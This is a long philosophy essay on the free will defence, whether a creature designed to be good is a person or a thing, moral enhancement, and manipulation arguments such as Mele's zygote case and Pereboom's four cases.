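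Flew can't answer this by insisting on what "free" means. But giving up the word weakens Plantinga's case, because nearly everyone values freedom and few of us have any settled opinion about unfettered actions. His defense requires that the shopkeeper's honesty would be worth so much less if her character had made it certain that the difference justifies allowing murder. Pruss (2002) defends the theist in *A New Free Will Defense*, but concedes that a compatibilist may not see the same deep value in this kind of freedom.

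Plantinga takes Mackie's objection more seriously, because Mackie could drop determinism and still ask why God didn't make people who always happen to choose well. Plantinga replies that the claim that God can create free people such that they always do right is ambiguous. It might mean that God creates free people and brings it about that they always freely do right. Plantinga thinks this is contradictory, because people whom God causes to do right are not doing it freely. Or it might mean that God creates free people and they always do right. This is possible, but whether it happens is up to them.

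Plantinga defends the same point in *Pike and Possible Persons* (1966) with an analogy about hiring. An employer wants someone who will do a job of his own free will. Jones must not only be able to do the job, but also be someone who would do it if left free to refuse. If nobody would, no amount of money or power will let the employer hire such a person. Flew and Mackie ask why God didn't create only people who would always freely do right, and Plantinga answers that perhaps God couldn't.

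In 1974, Plantinga restated the defence in terms of significant freedom. A person is significantly free if she is free to do or not do something that it would be wrong to do, or wrong not to do. Being free to choose tea or coffee is normally not enough. Plantinga claims in *God, Freedom, and Evil* that a world of significantly free creatures who do more good than evil is better, other things being equal, than a world without free creatures (quoted in Cohen 2025, *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*).

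### Ruth and the wallet

Plantinga's later version also relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Suppose God is considering creating a woman called Ruth, who will one day find a wallet on an empty train. In World A she freely hands it in, and in World B she freely keeps it. The two worlds are exactly alike until she decides, so she has the same parents, debts and conscience in both. God can produce this shared history, but it doesn't determine whether she hands in the wallet.

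Suppose Ruth would keep the wallet if God produced this history and left her free. Then he can't make World A actual. If he leaves her free, he gets World B, and if he causes her to hand the wallet in, he gets a third world, in which she isn't free in the matter. World A is still possible, because Ruth is able to hand the wallet in freely, but God would need her cooperation to make it actual. If Plantinga is right, an omnipotent maker cannot bring about everything that is possible, and Mackie's third step is false.

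Boone explains Plantinga's terms in *Must God Create the Best Available Creatures?* God strongly actualises a world if he brings about everything in it himself, and weakly actualises it if he brings about enough of it that creatures' free actions bring about the rest. Leibniz thought that God could have created any possible world and chose the best. Plantinga considers the first claim a mistake and calls it "Leibniz' lapse".

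If God gave Ruth a life without debts, perhaps she would hand in the wallet but lie to her sister about their mother's will. Ruth suffers from what Plantinga calls transworld depravity if something like this would happen whatever life God gave her. More exactly, for any possible world in which Ruth is significantly free and never does wrong, there is some choice she would get wrong if God produced that world's history up to that choice and left the choice to her. This doesn't mean that she has a wicked nature or that anything forces her to sin. She could do right each time, but God can't create her with significant freedom and have her always do right.

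God could create somebody else instead. Plantinga replies that possibly every creature God could make has transworld depravity, meaning that it would do wrong at least once if it were created with significant freedom. God could then prevent wrongdoing only by creating nobody with significant freedom. Plantinga doesn't claim that this is true, or even likely. Mackie had said that the existence of God and the existence of evil contradict each other, so one consistent story containing both would be enough to refute him.

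Boone thinks the story is very unlikely. He can believe that any one possible person has transworld depravity, or even a particular pair such as Adam and Eve, but not that God could search through billions or trillions of possible people without finding an exception. He recognises that this point is weaker if the story only has to be possible. But a believer who wants to know why there is wrongdoing, and not just whether it is consistent with God's existence, will want a more likely explanation.

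There may also be no facts about what Ruth would freely do. If God never creates her, and nothing about her character or circumstances settles the choice, what could make it true that she would have kept the wallet? The philosopher Robert Adams has raised this question. If there are no such facts, transworld depravity makes no sense as Plantinga defines it, but a maker who leaves Ruth free is no better placed to ensure that she does right, because he could find out what she would do only by creating her.

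If there are such facts, they might be more favorable to a maker than they are in Plantinga's story. Perhaps God knows that another woman, Anna, would freely do right all her life, and creates her for that reason. Plantinga has to accept that Anna is free, although God selected her for her conduct and it was never in doubt. The philosopher Richard Gale, whose argument Pruss discusses, would say that God has too much control for Anna to be free. Someone who presses a button connected to a chance process, knowing that it will in fact release poison gas into a stadium, has brought about the release. In the same way, God would have brought about everything Anna does. Pruss suggests in reply that someone brings about a foreseen result, in the sense that matters here, only if he intends it. That may help with Ruth, whose theft God foresees without intending, but not with Anna, because God created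 her so that she would do right.

Boone and Pruss also criticise the fifth step of Mackie's argument, which says that a wholly good maker would make only people who always freely do right. Boone points out that if God always had to prefer the better creature, and even one possible creature would never sin, God could never allow anyone to sin. He doubts that anyone would then be genuinely free to sin. In his view, God creates people innocent but able to go wrong, and need not pass over those who will. Pruss reaches a similar conclusion from the belief that God exists necessarily and creates everyone else. If God's nature prevented him from making anyone who does wrong, nobody other than God could do wrong. Pruss thinks that many compatibilists, as well as libertarians, would deny that such creatures had significant freedom. The argument depends on the maker being unable to make anything worse,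 so it doesn't apply to the kind being, whose maker could have made it cruel.

### Can a compatibilist use the free will defence?

Compatibilists seem unable to use the free will defence, because they think God could have chosen laws and starting conditions for a deterministic world in which free people never do wrong. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, argues that libertarians face a problem almost as serious, and that both groups can solve their problems in the same way.

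Bishop begins with a strategy that God could use if determinism were false. God gives the first person a mind whose beliefs, desires and powers of reasoning make it very likely, but not certain, that she will do right. Bishop thinks a sensible libertarian shouldn't object to this. Nobody chooses the mind she starts reasoning with, and if that made people unfree, only self-created beings could be free. God then waits, and if he knows she is about to go wrong, he directly causes the decision that her own reasons had made likely. He does the same for everyone else and for every later choice.

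Most of the time God wouldn't have to intervene, and Bishop thinks people would then meet even the libertarian's conditions for freedom. He relies on Harry Frankfurt's argument that someone can be responsible for an act even if another agent stood ready to make her do it but never had to. When God does intervene, the person isn't strictly free, so Bishop says she acts "freely*". Her reasons favoured the right act and she did it, but God supplied a link that would otherwise have been missing. Nobody in that world could detect the difference between acting freely and acting freely*, and Bishop doubts that it could be important enough to justify all the wrongdoing in history.

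Some libertarians will say that it is, because on those occasions God made the decision and the person didn't. They hold that a free agent must bring about her act herself, and that it isn't enough for events in her mind to cause it. Bishop answers that theists can't easily say this, because they believe that creatures depend on God for their power to act. If people are physical creatures, then bringing something about must consist in physical events, including events in their minds. If people are partly non-physical, Bishop sees no good basis for claiming that God's causing an act stops a creature from causing it too. This last answer is not very satisfying. If Ruth was about to pocket the wallet and God replaced her decision with a better one, most of us would be reluctant to call the better decision hers, whether or not she is wholly physical.

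Bishop proposes that the good that justifies the risk is love between people, for which freedom is only one requirement. If a woman discovered that a powerful agent had secretly manipulated every choice she and her partner made in forming and continuing their relationship, she would feel betrayed and think less of the relationship, even if the choices had been free. A friend who merely introduced the couple would not damage it in this way, because he arranged one part of the relationship and left the rest to them. A God who ensured that everyone always did right would be like the manipulator, so he might have a good reason not to do it, even though he could do it without making anyone unfree. Bishop admits that nobody can conclusively settle whether uncontrived love is worth so much.

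A compatibilist can accept all of this and apply it to the kind being. If the neighbour feels cheated on learning that someone designed his companion to be fond of lonely people, he may be right that the friendship lacks something, but he would need another argument to conclude that the being did not visit him freely.

Bishop worries that his solution may undermine the belief in God it seems to support. A God who knows everything can't create a deterministic world without knowing what every person in it will do, and if he is good he will choose the world partly on that basis. Picking a world at random wouldn't help, since he would still know what he was creating. To avoid contriving people's relationships, he would have to create an indeterministic world and then not interfere in it. So even a compatibilist who uses this defence needs determinism to be false, though not because determinism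 would take away anyone's freedom. Bishop isn't sure that an omnipotent creator could keep enough distance even then.

### Beings without temptation

Smart (1961), in *Omnipotence, Evil and Supermen*, argues against Flew and Mackie that even if freedom is compatible with determinism, it doesn't follow that God could have made people wholly good. We call people good partly because of how they deal with fear, greed and anger. A man who runs into a burning house to save a child is brave, but if he knew fire couldn't hurt him, running in would take no courage. Smart thinks God could ensure that people never do wrong only by making them without the inclinations that tempt us, and then our reasons for calling anyone good would no longer apply.

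Flew replied that God could leave people's inclinations as they are and give them more strength of character and a stronger sense of duty. Smart, in *Probably* (1962), complains that Flew treats these traits as unrelated to a person's particular dispositions. The complaint has some force, because a hot-tempered man's strength of character consists partly of what he has learned to do when he is angry, and it isn't clear what it would mean to give him more of it without changing anything else about him.

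Smart's point works better for courage than for kindness. The kind being noticed that the neighbour was lonely and went to keep him company, and "kind" seems the right word for that even though it wasn't tempted to stay at home. Davies (1992), in *The Problem of Evil*, makes a similar point about paradise, where there would be no danger and so no courage, but people could still love each other and do good. Besides, Mackie needs only people who always freely do right, whether or not they would deserve much credit for it.

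Cohen suggests another way God could have prevented wrongdoing. Some free choices are morally innocent, meaning that the agent can do otherwise but none of her options is wrong or required. If choices are valuable because the agent could have done otherwise, innocent choices must have some value too. God could have created people who face only innocent choices, and made up for any loss of value by creating more people. For example, if a significantly free act is worth twice as much as an innocent one, he could create twice as many people. This reply would fail if no amount of innocent freedom could make up for the loss of significant freedom. But it doesn't require compatibilism, or the rejection of anything Plantinga says about transworld depravity.

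It gives the maker free beings that never do wrong, but they would never freely do their duty either, because none of their free choices would be about whether to do it. If the kind being's only free choice was which cake to bring, then it didn't freely decide to visit, which was the decision the neighbour wanted to thank someone for.

### Kant's automaton

Plantinga assumes that God can create Ruth and then leave her choice to her. A human maker can walk away from what she has made. But Davies quotes Flew's observation that the doctrine of creation seems to make every creature utterly dependent on God as its sustaining cause for as long as it exists. If so, even a theist has reason to doubt the libertarian's claim that God can't cause a free act.

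Kant considers a related difficulty in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). Leibniz described the mind as a kind of spiritual automaton, moved by ideas as a clock is moved by weights and springs. Kant thinks such a mind would be no freer than a turnspit (5:97), because each idea would follow from an earlier state, and the agent has no power over the past when she acts. He would therefore reject Flew's account of the shopkeeper, because although her honesty is inside her, its causes go back to a time before she could do anything about them.

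Bringing in God seems to make matters worse. If God created people, and they really exist in time rather than only appearing to, then whatever they do ultimately depends on something entirely outside their power. A human being would be a puppet, or an automaton that a supreme craftsman had built and wound up, like those of Vaucanson (5:101). Jacques de Vaucanson was a French inventor who amazed Paris in the 1730s with a mechanical flute player and duck. Kant allows that this human automaton would be conscious of itself and could think, but it would still be deluded if it took its awareness of its own activity for freedom. So for Kant the experience of deciding can't show that a maker left the decision open.

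Kant's solution depends on his distinction between appearances and things in themselves. He argues that time belongs to how human beings experience things, not to things as they are in themselves. One event can determine another only if it comes first, so this kind of determination holds only among appearances. Since God creates the beings that appear, not their appearances, Kant concludes that God causes people to exist without causing what they do in time (5:102). If that is right, the craftsman comparison fails, because a craftsman works in time, and winding up his machine starts a series of events that ends with the machine's movements.

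Kant returned to the problem in *The Metaphysic of Morals*, in a note to a passage about parents and children (6:280). He says we can form no concept of how God could create free beings, because that first act would seem to fix everything they later do. But the contradiction arises only if we assume that a cause must come before its effect, which has no place in a relation between beings outside time. He thinks philosophy can show only this, and that we still cannot comprehend how God could have made people free.

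This answer requires us to believe that time is not a feature of things in themselves. Kant insists that otherwise we are left with Spinoza's view, on which people are merely properties of God and their actions are really his. The answer also makes it hard to see how Ruth could make her choice on a particular train on a particular day, since the self that makes it is not in time at all. And even if nothing in God's act comes before her choice, she still depends on him for her existence. If he is responsible for there being such a self, he may seem responsible for what it chooses too. Kant denies that this follows, but he has ruled out any explanation of how a free being can have a creator. He concedes that his solution is difficult and obscure, and asks whether anyone has found an easier one (5:103).

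What Kant says of God would not help a human maker like the kind being's, who worked in time and with physical materials. But parents also produce children in time and by physical means, and Kant doesn't conclude that the children are automata. In the passage to which he attached the note, he says that we can't conceive of a physical process producing a being with freedom, and that parents may not treat a child as something they have manufactured. By his reasoning, then, coming out of a workshop would not prove that a being was unfree, and its maker could not claim to have manufactured its freedom.

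### What each side has to reject

Flew has to reject the principle that a choice can't be free if someone else's act determined it. He can then keep the premise that an omnipotent maker can bring about anything possible, including free choices. Mackie also has to reject the principle if God is to guarantee that people always choose well. Otherwise, he can only hope that some possible people would. Plantinga keeps the principle and so rejects the premise about omnipotence. Hick does the same, at least for freedom in relation to God. Kant also denies that a creator can produce free acts, but his reason is that creation does not extend to what people do in time.

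Bishop's compatibilist does not need to dispute that premise, because she rejects the claim that a wholly good maker would make only people who always freely do right. Boone and Pruss also reject this claim. Smart can accept that freedom is compatible with determinism, but he must deny that beings immune to temptation would still be good in the sense we apply to people.

Much less of this matters for the kind being, whose maker was neither omnipotent nor perfectly good, but the principle about determined choices still does. Anyone who accepts that principle must say either that the maker left some real chance that the being would stay at home that evening, or that the being did not visit freely. Anyone who rejects it must explain how the being's position differs from that of the hypnotist's patient. The answer that the being's judgement was working will satisfy only those who don't mind that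 somebody else decided how it would work.

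## Would a creature built to be good be a person or only a thing?

In *Against Heresies*, the second-century bishop Irenaeus argues against opponents who taught that some people are good by nature and others bad. He replies that naturally good people would then deserve no praise, because their maker created them that way, and that nobody could fault the bad ones either (IV.37.2). He also considers the complaint that God should have made angels and human beings incapable of disobeying him. He says such creatures would do good by compulsion, mechanically and without judgement, unable to do otherwise. Since goodness would have come to them without effort, they would neither understand what was good about it nor enjoy it, and they would deserve no credit for it (IV.37.6).

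Kant goes further in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), where he says that man "must make or have made himself" whatever he is morally, good or evil (6:44). Otherwise nobody could hold him responsible for it, and he would be neither morally good nor morally evil. Saying that God created people good can only mean that he created them for good, with a predisposition towards it. They become good by freely making the moral law their own principle, which nobody else can do for them. On this view, the kind being's maker could give it a predisposition towards good but could not make it good. If nothing about its moral character is its own doing, it looks like a thing by the definition Kant gave four years later.

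These arguments suggest that the kind being is good only in the way that a kitchen knife is good. A good knife cuts well because somebody made it well, and nobody thanks the knife. The comparison is persuasive partly because it involves four claims at once, all of them true of knives:

1. The creature cannot do wrong.
2. Its goodness is its maker's achievement.
3. There is no one there to reason with.
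4. It exists for somebody else's purpose.

A being built to be good need not resemble a knife in all these ways, and some of the resemblances matter much more than others.

### Deserving praise without being able to do wrong

Suppose the kind being really can't do wrong. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, Wolf (1980) argues that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can be responsible for it even if she could not have done otherwise, but someone who does wrong is responsible only if she could have done otherwise. Wolf would therefore agree with Irenaeus in excusing people whose maker had left them unable to do anything but wrong, but unlike him, she would not withhold praise from people made good.

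Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*, describe an example from Wolf's *Freedom within Reason*. A woman sees a boy drowning and jumps in to save him without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she couldn't have stayed on the beach. Wolf thinks she deserves praise. But if a deprived childhood has left a man unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, Wolf thinks he does not deserve blame for doing wrong.

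Wolf explains the difference by saying that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. The rescuer shows that she has this ability by using it, but a wrongdoer isn't using it, so we have to find out whether he has it. Wolf doesn't think responsibility also requires the ability to act against every good reason. The rescuer would be no more admirable if she had also been capable of watching the boy drown for no reason.

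Martin Luther seems to have been responsible in the same way as the rescuer. We may praise her so readily only because praise harms nobody, but Luther was in danger of punishment. In 1521 an imperial assembly at Worms ordered him to take back his writings. He refused, and according to tradition said, "Here I stand, I can do no other," though historians doubt that he used those words. Daniel Dennett points out in *Elbow Room* (1984) that Luther was not trying to avoid responsibility. His conscience had made it impossible for him to recant, and he expected the assembly to judge him for refusing. A man who failed to appear because someone had locked him in a cellar could also say that he could do no other, but he would be offering an excuse.

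Fischer and Ravizza agree with Wolf about praise, but they deny that blame is different. In their Frankfurt-style example, Joe decides to push a child off a pier. Max wants him to do it and has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that will make him go ahead if he wavers. Joe doesn't waver, and the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet he is surely to blame. In a matching case, Martha rescues a drowning child without considering any alternative. If she had considered not helping, irresistible guilt would have driven her into the water anyway. They think Joe deserves blame and Martha deserves praise because each acts exactly as they would have without the device or the guilt.

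Martha's guilt plays no part in her rescue of the child, whereas the being's kindness both makes its visit inevitable and produces it. In another version of Martha's case, Maxine uses a device to make her decide to save the child, and Fischer and Ravizza think that Martha is then not responsible. The being's kindness resembles that device only in coming from another agent. It works as the commitment of Wolf's rescuer does, through an understanding of what someone else needs. A critic who wants to deny the being praise should therefore object to where its kindness came from, since being unable to do wrong doesn't disqualify Wolf's rescuer from praise.

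### God and the saints

Traditional Christians have a further reason to deny that a being unable to do wrong is only a thing. They believe that God cannot do wrong and that the saints in heaven can no longer sin, but they don't regard God or the saints as things. Kant doesn't regard a being with a perfectly good will as a thing either. In the *Groundwork* (4:414), he says that commands do not apply to such a will, because it already wills what the moral law requires.

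Mawson (2005), in *Freedom, human and divine*, responds to a dilemma that Wes Morriston raised for believers. If the ability to choose evil is a real power, an all-powerful God ought to have it. If it is only a liability to fail, it is hard to see why God would give it to people, or how its value could explain why he permits evil. Mawson answers that the same ability can be a power for human beings and a liability for God. People have limited knowledge, so doing less than they ought sometimes seems reasonable to them, and the ability to do what seems most reasonable is worth having. God knows everything, so he has no use for an ability to act on a mistake.

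Mawson supports this with a story about a friend who has gone on holiday and asked you to open her post. Three employers offer her jobs. You know that one of the jobs would be wrong for her to take and would make her unhappy. If you kept quiet about that offer, she would happily accept one of the others and never find out. Most people feel there is at least some reason to tell her. Mawson concludes that it is good for her to be able to choose badly, even though it would not be good for her to do so.

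The kind being has limited knowledge too, and so did its maker. Suppose its maker thought it kind to hide bad news from the sick. If the being could never depart from her idea of kindness, it would sometimes be unable to do right. This is a good reason to want the being to be able to disagree with its maker, but a weaker reason to want it to be able to do what it knows is wrong. Mawson's story may persuade us mainly because we think the friend should be allowed to use her own judgement.

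Libertarians have a different answer about the saints. Hebblethwaite (1985), in *Freedom, Evil and Farrer*, argues that the saints' goodness is now secure but that they formed it during their lives, through choices that could have gone the other way. He quotes Hick's remark that even God cannot create beings who have already come to be good through their own free choices. The philosopher Robert Kane similarly argues that if Luther really could not recant, he was responsible because his earlier choices, at least some of which could have gone otherwise, had helped to make him a man who couldn't.

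This explains how someone can deserve credit for goodness that no longer wavers, but not why God is a person, since he never struggled to become good. Hebblethwaite limits his claim to finite persons. A libertarian can add that nobody else gave God his goodness, but then the objection to the kind being is that its goodness was a gift. Many Christians also believe that baptised infants who die go to heaven, though they never made a moral choice. If they are persons there, being a person doesn't require earning a good character.

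The eleventh-century theologian Anselm saw that being unable to sin and having a will fixed by someone else raise separate problems. In *On Free Will*, he argues that the power to sin is no part of freedom, because God and the good angels lack it. But in *On the Fall of the Devil*, he imagines God making an angel in stages, and says that if God gave it only a will for what is right, so that it could will nothing else, its will would be neither just nor unjust. That would weaken the claim to merit of a creature built to be good, but it wouldn't show that the creature was a thing, because Anselm's half-finished angel still wills and thinks.

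### Whose achievement is its goodness?

The maker achieved something by producing a being with a good character, but the being may also achieve something by acting well. Praising the maker needn't reduce the praise due to the being. If a violin teacher turns a clumsy child into a fine player, the child still deserves credit for playing well at a concert, even though the teacher deserves credit for the teaching.

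Irenaeus thinks a gift can sometimes be to the recipient's credit. He describes the good that obedient people possess as "given indeed by God, but preserved by themselves" (IV.37.1). Kant also allows that a person may need supernatural help to become good, and that this help might remove obstacles or give him new strength. But the person must accept the help and make it part of his own principles before the goodness counts as his. Kant objects to the idea that someone could become good by waiting idly for another being to make him good.

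The kind being could do something like this with the character it received. Over the years it might notice that its visits make some people dependent on it, decide that it has been enjoying their gratitude too much, and start encouraging them to see their families. Its maker gave it the concern for others that prompted these changes, but the being used that concern to judge and change its own behavior, and a knife can't do anything like that with its sharpness.

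Kant would want more, because he thinks people must freely choose their most basic moral principle. He argues that only another principle could explain why someone freely adopted a given one, and that principle would need explaining in the same way, without end. He concludes that the ultimate ground of the choice is inscrutable. But if we can't see how an ordinary person meets his requirement, we can hardly be confident that a being built to be kind fails it just because we know who built it.

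Kant also blames the malicious liar despite his bad upbringing, and in *Religion* he extends this to every wrong act. If the liar's upbringing doesn't make the lie any less his own, it is not clear why a maker's influence should make a kind visit any less the being's own. A Kantian critic could reply that Kant is talking about humans, whom he already believes to be free. But the critic would then have to show that the being lacks this freedom, and its good character doesn't show that.

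The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *On Descartes' "Discourse Touching the Method of Using One's Reason Rightly"* (1870), didn't care whether his goodness was his own achievement. He told his audience that if some great power offered to make him always think what was true and do what was right, he would accept at once, even if he had to become a sort of clock and be wound up every morning. "The only freedom I care about is the freedom to do right," he said, and he would give away the freedom to do wrong to anyone who wanted it.

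The journalist R. H. Hutton was appalled, and in *Professor Huxley as a Machine*, published the same year in *The Spectator*, he argues that the freedom to do right is no freedom at all without the freedom to do wrong. Clockwork, he says, is meant to rule out choice, and Huxley's suffering for the truth is a sacrifice only because Huxley could have avoided it. Hutton adds that the sun and the seasons are far more reliable than people, but we don't trust them as we trust a friend because we don't think they are free. He allows that a clockwork Huxley might seem free and become even more popular, but only until people found out he was clockwork.

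Hutton and Huxley are partly talking about different things. Good conduct matters to the people it affects, whoever deserves the credit. A man with a violent temper may sensibly care more about his children's safety than about earning credit for controlling himself. If he could remove his temper by becoming Huxley's clock, his children would probably want him to. Hutton gives no good reason to refuse the man this change, but he does show that we could not thank the clock for its restraint as we would thank a man who had struggled.

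Even so, Huxley would deserve some credit for accepting the offer, as a drinker does for giving a friend his car keys before a party. The kind being was never made such an offer. On the other hand, it isn't wound up every morning, and Hutton's comparisons with a sneeze and a magnet don't fit it well. A sneeze involves no thought about whether the airways need clearing, whereas the being visits the neighbour because it has understood that he is lonely.

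### Is there anyone to reason with?

If there were nobody there to reason with, the kind being would be like a knife. The neighbour could only manage it, which is what Strawson meant by taking the objective attitude. But someone who can't do wrong may have excellent judgement, as Wolf's rescuer does, although Irenaeus assumes that creatures who could do only good would have none. You will never persuade the rescuer to leave a child to drown, because there is no good argument for it, but you might well persuade her to throw a rope instead of jumping in.

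Hebblethwaite doubts that creatures designed to believe and do the right things could really think. He is replying to Mackie, who suggested in a later book that God could have made beings whose desires were always good and whose beliefs were always caused by the facts in the proper way. Hebblethwaite says that thinking requires us to stand back from causal processes and assess whether an argument is valid, which is more than reacting to a stimulus. Some causes of belief do bypass assessment. If a blow to the head makes a student believe a theorem, she hasn't assessed anything. But if she believes it because she has checked each step of the proof, a compatibilist will say that her checking caused the belief. A libertarian may still think that she needed to be able to reach a different conclusion. But that would be a problem for anyone whose thoughts have determining causes, whether or not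 somebody designed her to be good.

Hebblethwaite also borrows an example from the theologian Austin Farrer that suits the kind being well. On a free day, we are invited to visit someone we love, and we accept immediately. We have no reason to refuse, and anyone who knew us could have predicted our answer. Farrer asks what could be more voluntary. He was a libertarian who thought that we create such decisions, so he would not have called the visit voluntary if earlier causes had settled it. But his example shows that an act can be wholehearted and entirely our own even if we aren't tempted to do anything else.

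Cleverness alone would not make the kind being someone the neighbour could reason with about right and wrong. It might still be one of Tenenbaum's Humean beings, and Kant allows for something like them in a footnote to *Religion*. Suppose the neighbour asks the kind being whether his wife suffered at the end, and the being knows that she did. If it can consider only which answer will soothe him, its kindness does follow a fixed pattern, however cleverly it chooses its words. But if it can see that he has asked a serious question and may be entitled to the truth, he can argue with it about what it ought to say.

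### Blocking an act or changing a motive

Bioethicists have debated similar questions about moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical methods to make people morally better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed research into it because they feared that modern technology would let a few malicious people kill millions. John Harris objected in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011). He took his main idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people lost the freedom to fall, they could no longer choose the good, and there would be no virtue in doing it.

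Savulescu and Persson replied with a thought experiment in "Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine" (2012). They imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts and intentions. It does not intervene to prevent small lies or minor cheating. But if someone intends to commit murder and is certain to act on it, the machine alters his thoughts so that he changes his mind without noticing the interference. The machine works much like God in Bishop's strategy, and Savulescu and Persson likewise say that nearly everyone is left alone and refrains from murder as freely as before. They accept that the machine takes away the would-be murderer's freedom, but they think saving his victim is worth that loss.

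They deny that moral enhancement itself has to work like this. A treatment might instead strengthen people's sympathy and sense of fairness, so that they act for the same reasons as the most virtuous people do now. We don't think virtuous people are less free than the rest of us just because they are harder to tempt.

David DeGrazia also defended moral enhancement against Harris, in "Moral enhancement, freedom, and what we (should) value in moral behaviour" (2014). On his account, roughly, someone acts freely if she does what she prefers to do and identifies with that preference, unless she came to identify with it mainly through influences she would find alienating if she thought about them carefully. Someone who takes a drug to become more patient with her children could easily meet these conditions. DeGrazia also thinks we should value good behaviour not only for the freedom it displays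 but also because it affects other people. The kind being would probably meet his conditions too, although its maker chose the values it would use to judge its own origins.

Blocking an act differs from giving someone a good motive. Suppose Dan intends to kill his brother over an inheritance, and the God Machine makes him change his mind. His brother survives only because the designers put murder on the machine's list of forbidden acts, not because of anything Dan thought or felt about him. Dan may hate him as much as ever, and if someone asked why he had stopped, he would have to make up a reason.

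Now suppose that no machine intervenes, but that Dan chose a year ago to take a treatment that made him more sympathetic. When the idea of killing his brother occurs to him, he thinks of his brother's children and is ashamed. This time his brother survives because Dan noticed a reason not to kill him, one he can tell us, and cared about it. He is also likely to treat his brother better in other ways, which the God Machine would never make him do. In Kant's terms, the treatment removed an obstacle, but Dan still had to act on the reason he noticed.

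The God Machine and the treatment both change Dan's brain, so the difference between them isn't that one works from outside and the other from inside. A good motive has to be a concern for whatever makes the act right or wrong, so giving someone a new feeling isn't enough. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), doctors condition a violent young man to feel sick whenever he thinks of hurting anyone. He stops attacking people, but he still wants to, and the nausea gives him no understanding of why he shouldn't.

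Harris has a more practical objection to changing people's motives. He points out that the dispositions that lead people to do wrong are often ones they also need to do right. A drug that made Dan too gentle to kill his brother might also make him too gentle to defend his brother's children. This is a serious problem for crude treatments, and the God Machine at least avoids it by leaving people's characters alone. The objection shows that gentleness is not always a good motive, and that anyone trying to give Dan or the kind being a good character would have to include the judgement to know when gentleness is wrong. But it doesn't show that good motives make people unfree.

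### A creature made for a purpose

A critic might accept all this and still say the kind being is a thing because its maker produced it for a purpose. In his lecture "Existentialism Is a Humanism" (1946), Jean-Paul Sartre describes a craftsman who has to know what a paper-knife is for before he makes it, so its nature comes before its existence. Sartre says people who believe in a creator think of human beings in the same way. He didn't believe in one, and concluded that human beings exist first and then make themselves what they are.

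But someone can exist because of another person's plan and still have plans of her own. Some parents have had a child partly because they hoped she could donate bone marrow to a sick brother. Their purpose doesn't make her a thing, and they would wrong her if they treated her only as a source of bone marrow. Nobody can wrong a paper-knife by using it only to open letters. So a critic who complains that the maker uses the creature merely as a means is already assuming that it is more than a thing.

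Farrer thought that God never makes anything merely because it is useful for something else. According to Hebblethwaite, Farrer held that every natural agent must find its justification in what it naturally does. A human maker may have lower motives, and people can criticise her for them, especially if she designs beings to serve. But her motives don't determine what the being can do. A being built to keep lonely people company may still decide, after a long talk with a lonely neighbour, that he would be happier living near his sister, and help him move away.

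## Is being designed by someone different from being shaped by blind causes?

When the kind being helps the neighbour move to his sister's, it does something its maker never planned. A maker who knew far more could have chosen its character precisely so that it would decide to help him. Would the decision then be any less its own?

Some philosophers argue that if determinism is true, ordinary people are no more responsible for what they do than people whose character or conduct somebody has engineered. This is called a manipulation argument. It uses designed agents to question whether ordinary people are responsible, but we can also learn something about designed agents from the comparison.

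### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains the most famous case. In a deterministic universe, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She uses her knowledge of the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe to work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, she needs. She puts it together atom by atom inside a woman called Mary. It grows into a man called Ernie, who thirty years later performs the act that brings about the event. Mele doesn't say what the act is, but in later versions the man keeps the money from a lost wallet.

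Ernie is sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. Nobody threatens him and he has no compulsions. He thinks about what to do, judges that this act is best, and does it for that reason. He may have some unsheddable values, Mele's term for values that a person is psychologically unable to give up, but they play no part in this act. He therefore meets the conditions Mele thinks a compatibilist could accept as sufficient for acting freely, and we can suppose he meets any others compatibilists have proposed. Mele also lets us suppose that Diana planned everything else Ernie does, so nobody can say he is at least responsible for the rest of his life.

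Mele's zygote argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Ernie is not free or responsible for anything, because of the way his zygote came about in his deterministic universe.
2. In a deterministic universe, it makes no significant difference to someone's freedom or responsibility whether his zygote came about as Ernie's did or through ordinary conception.
3. Determinism therefore rules out freedom and responsibility.

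Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes Mele's support for each premise. Someone might think that Ernie isn't free because Diana has programmed him, much as an engineer programs a robot. To support the claim that ordinary conception is no different, Mele imagines a second deterministic universe in which the same zygote forms in Mary at the same moment in the usual way. Ernie's life there could be the same down to the smallest detail. He has no say in either universe about what produced the zygote, what the rest of the universe was like at the time, or what the laws of nature are. It is hard to see why his freedom should depend on whether a goddess or blind forces put the zygote's atoms together.

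Mele is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible, and so about this argument's conclusion, but he says the argument is a large part of what stops him from becoming a compatibilist. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, argues that ordinary people's intuitions about such cases don't support the argument.

### Professor Plum

The zygote argument moves from a goddess to ordinary conception in one step. Derk Pereboom's four-case argument covers a similar distance more gradually. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the cases as they appeared in Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001):

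1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him with something like radio. They produce his every state, moment by moment, including the reasoning that leads him to kill.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him to weigh reasons in a way that is often, though not always, selfish, and in his circumstances this causes him to kill.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to weigh reasons in the same selfish way, when he was too young to prevent it.
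4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a universe where physical causes determine everything, and he turned out just as selfish.

In Case 1, the scientists influence Plum at the time of the killing, and in Case 2 they do so earlier. Pereboom argues that this difference in timing is irrelevant. In Case 3, the influence comes from parents and neighbours, which is less strange, but Plum is no more able to escape it. In Case 4, nobody has set out to make him selfish, and determining causes operate everywhere rather than only in his upbringing.

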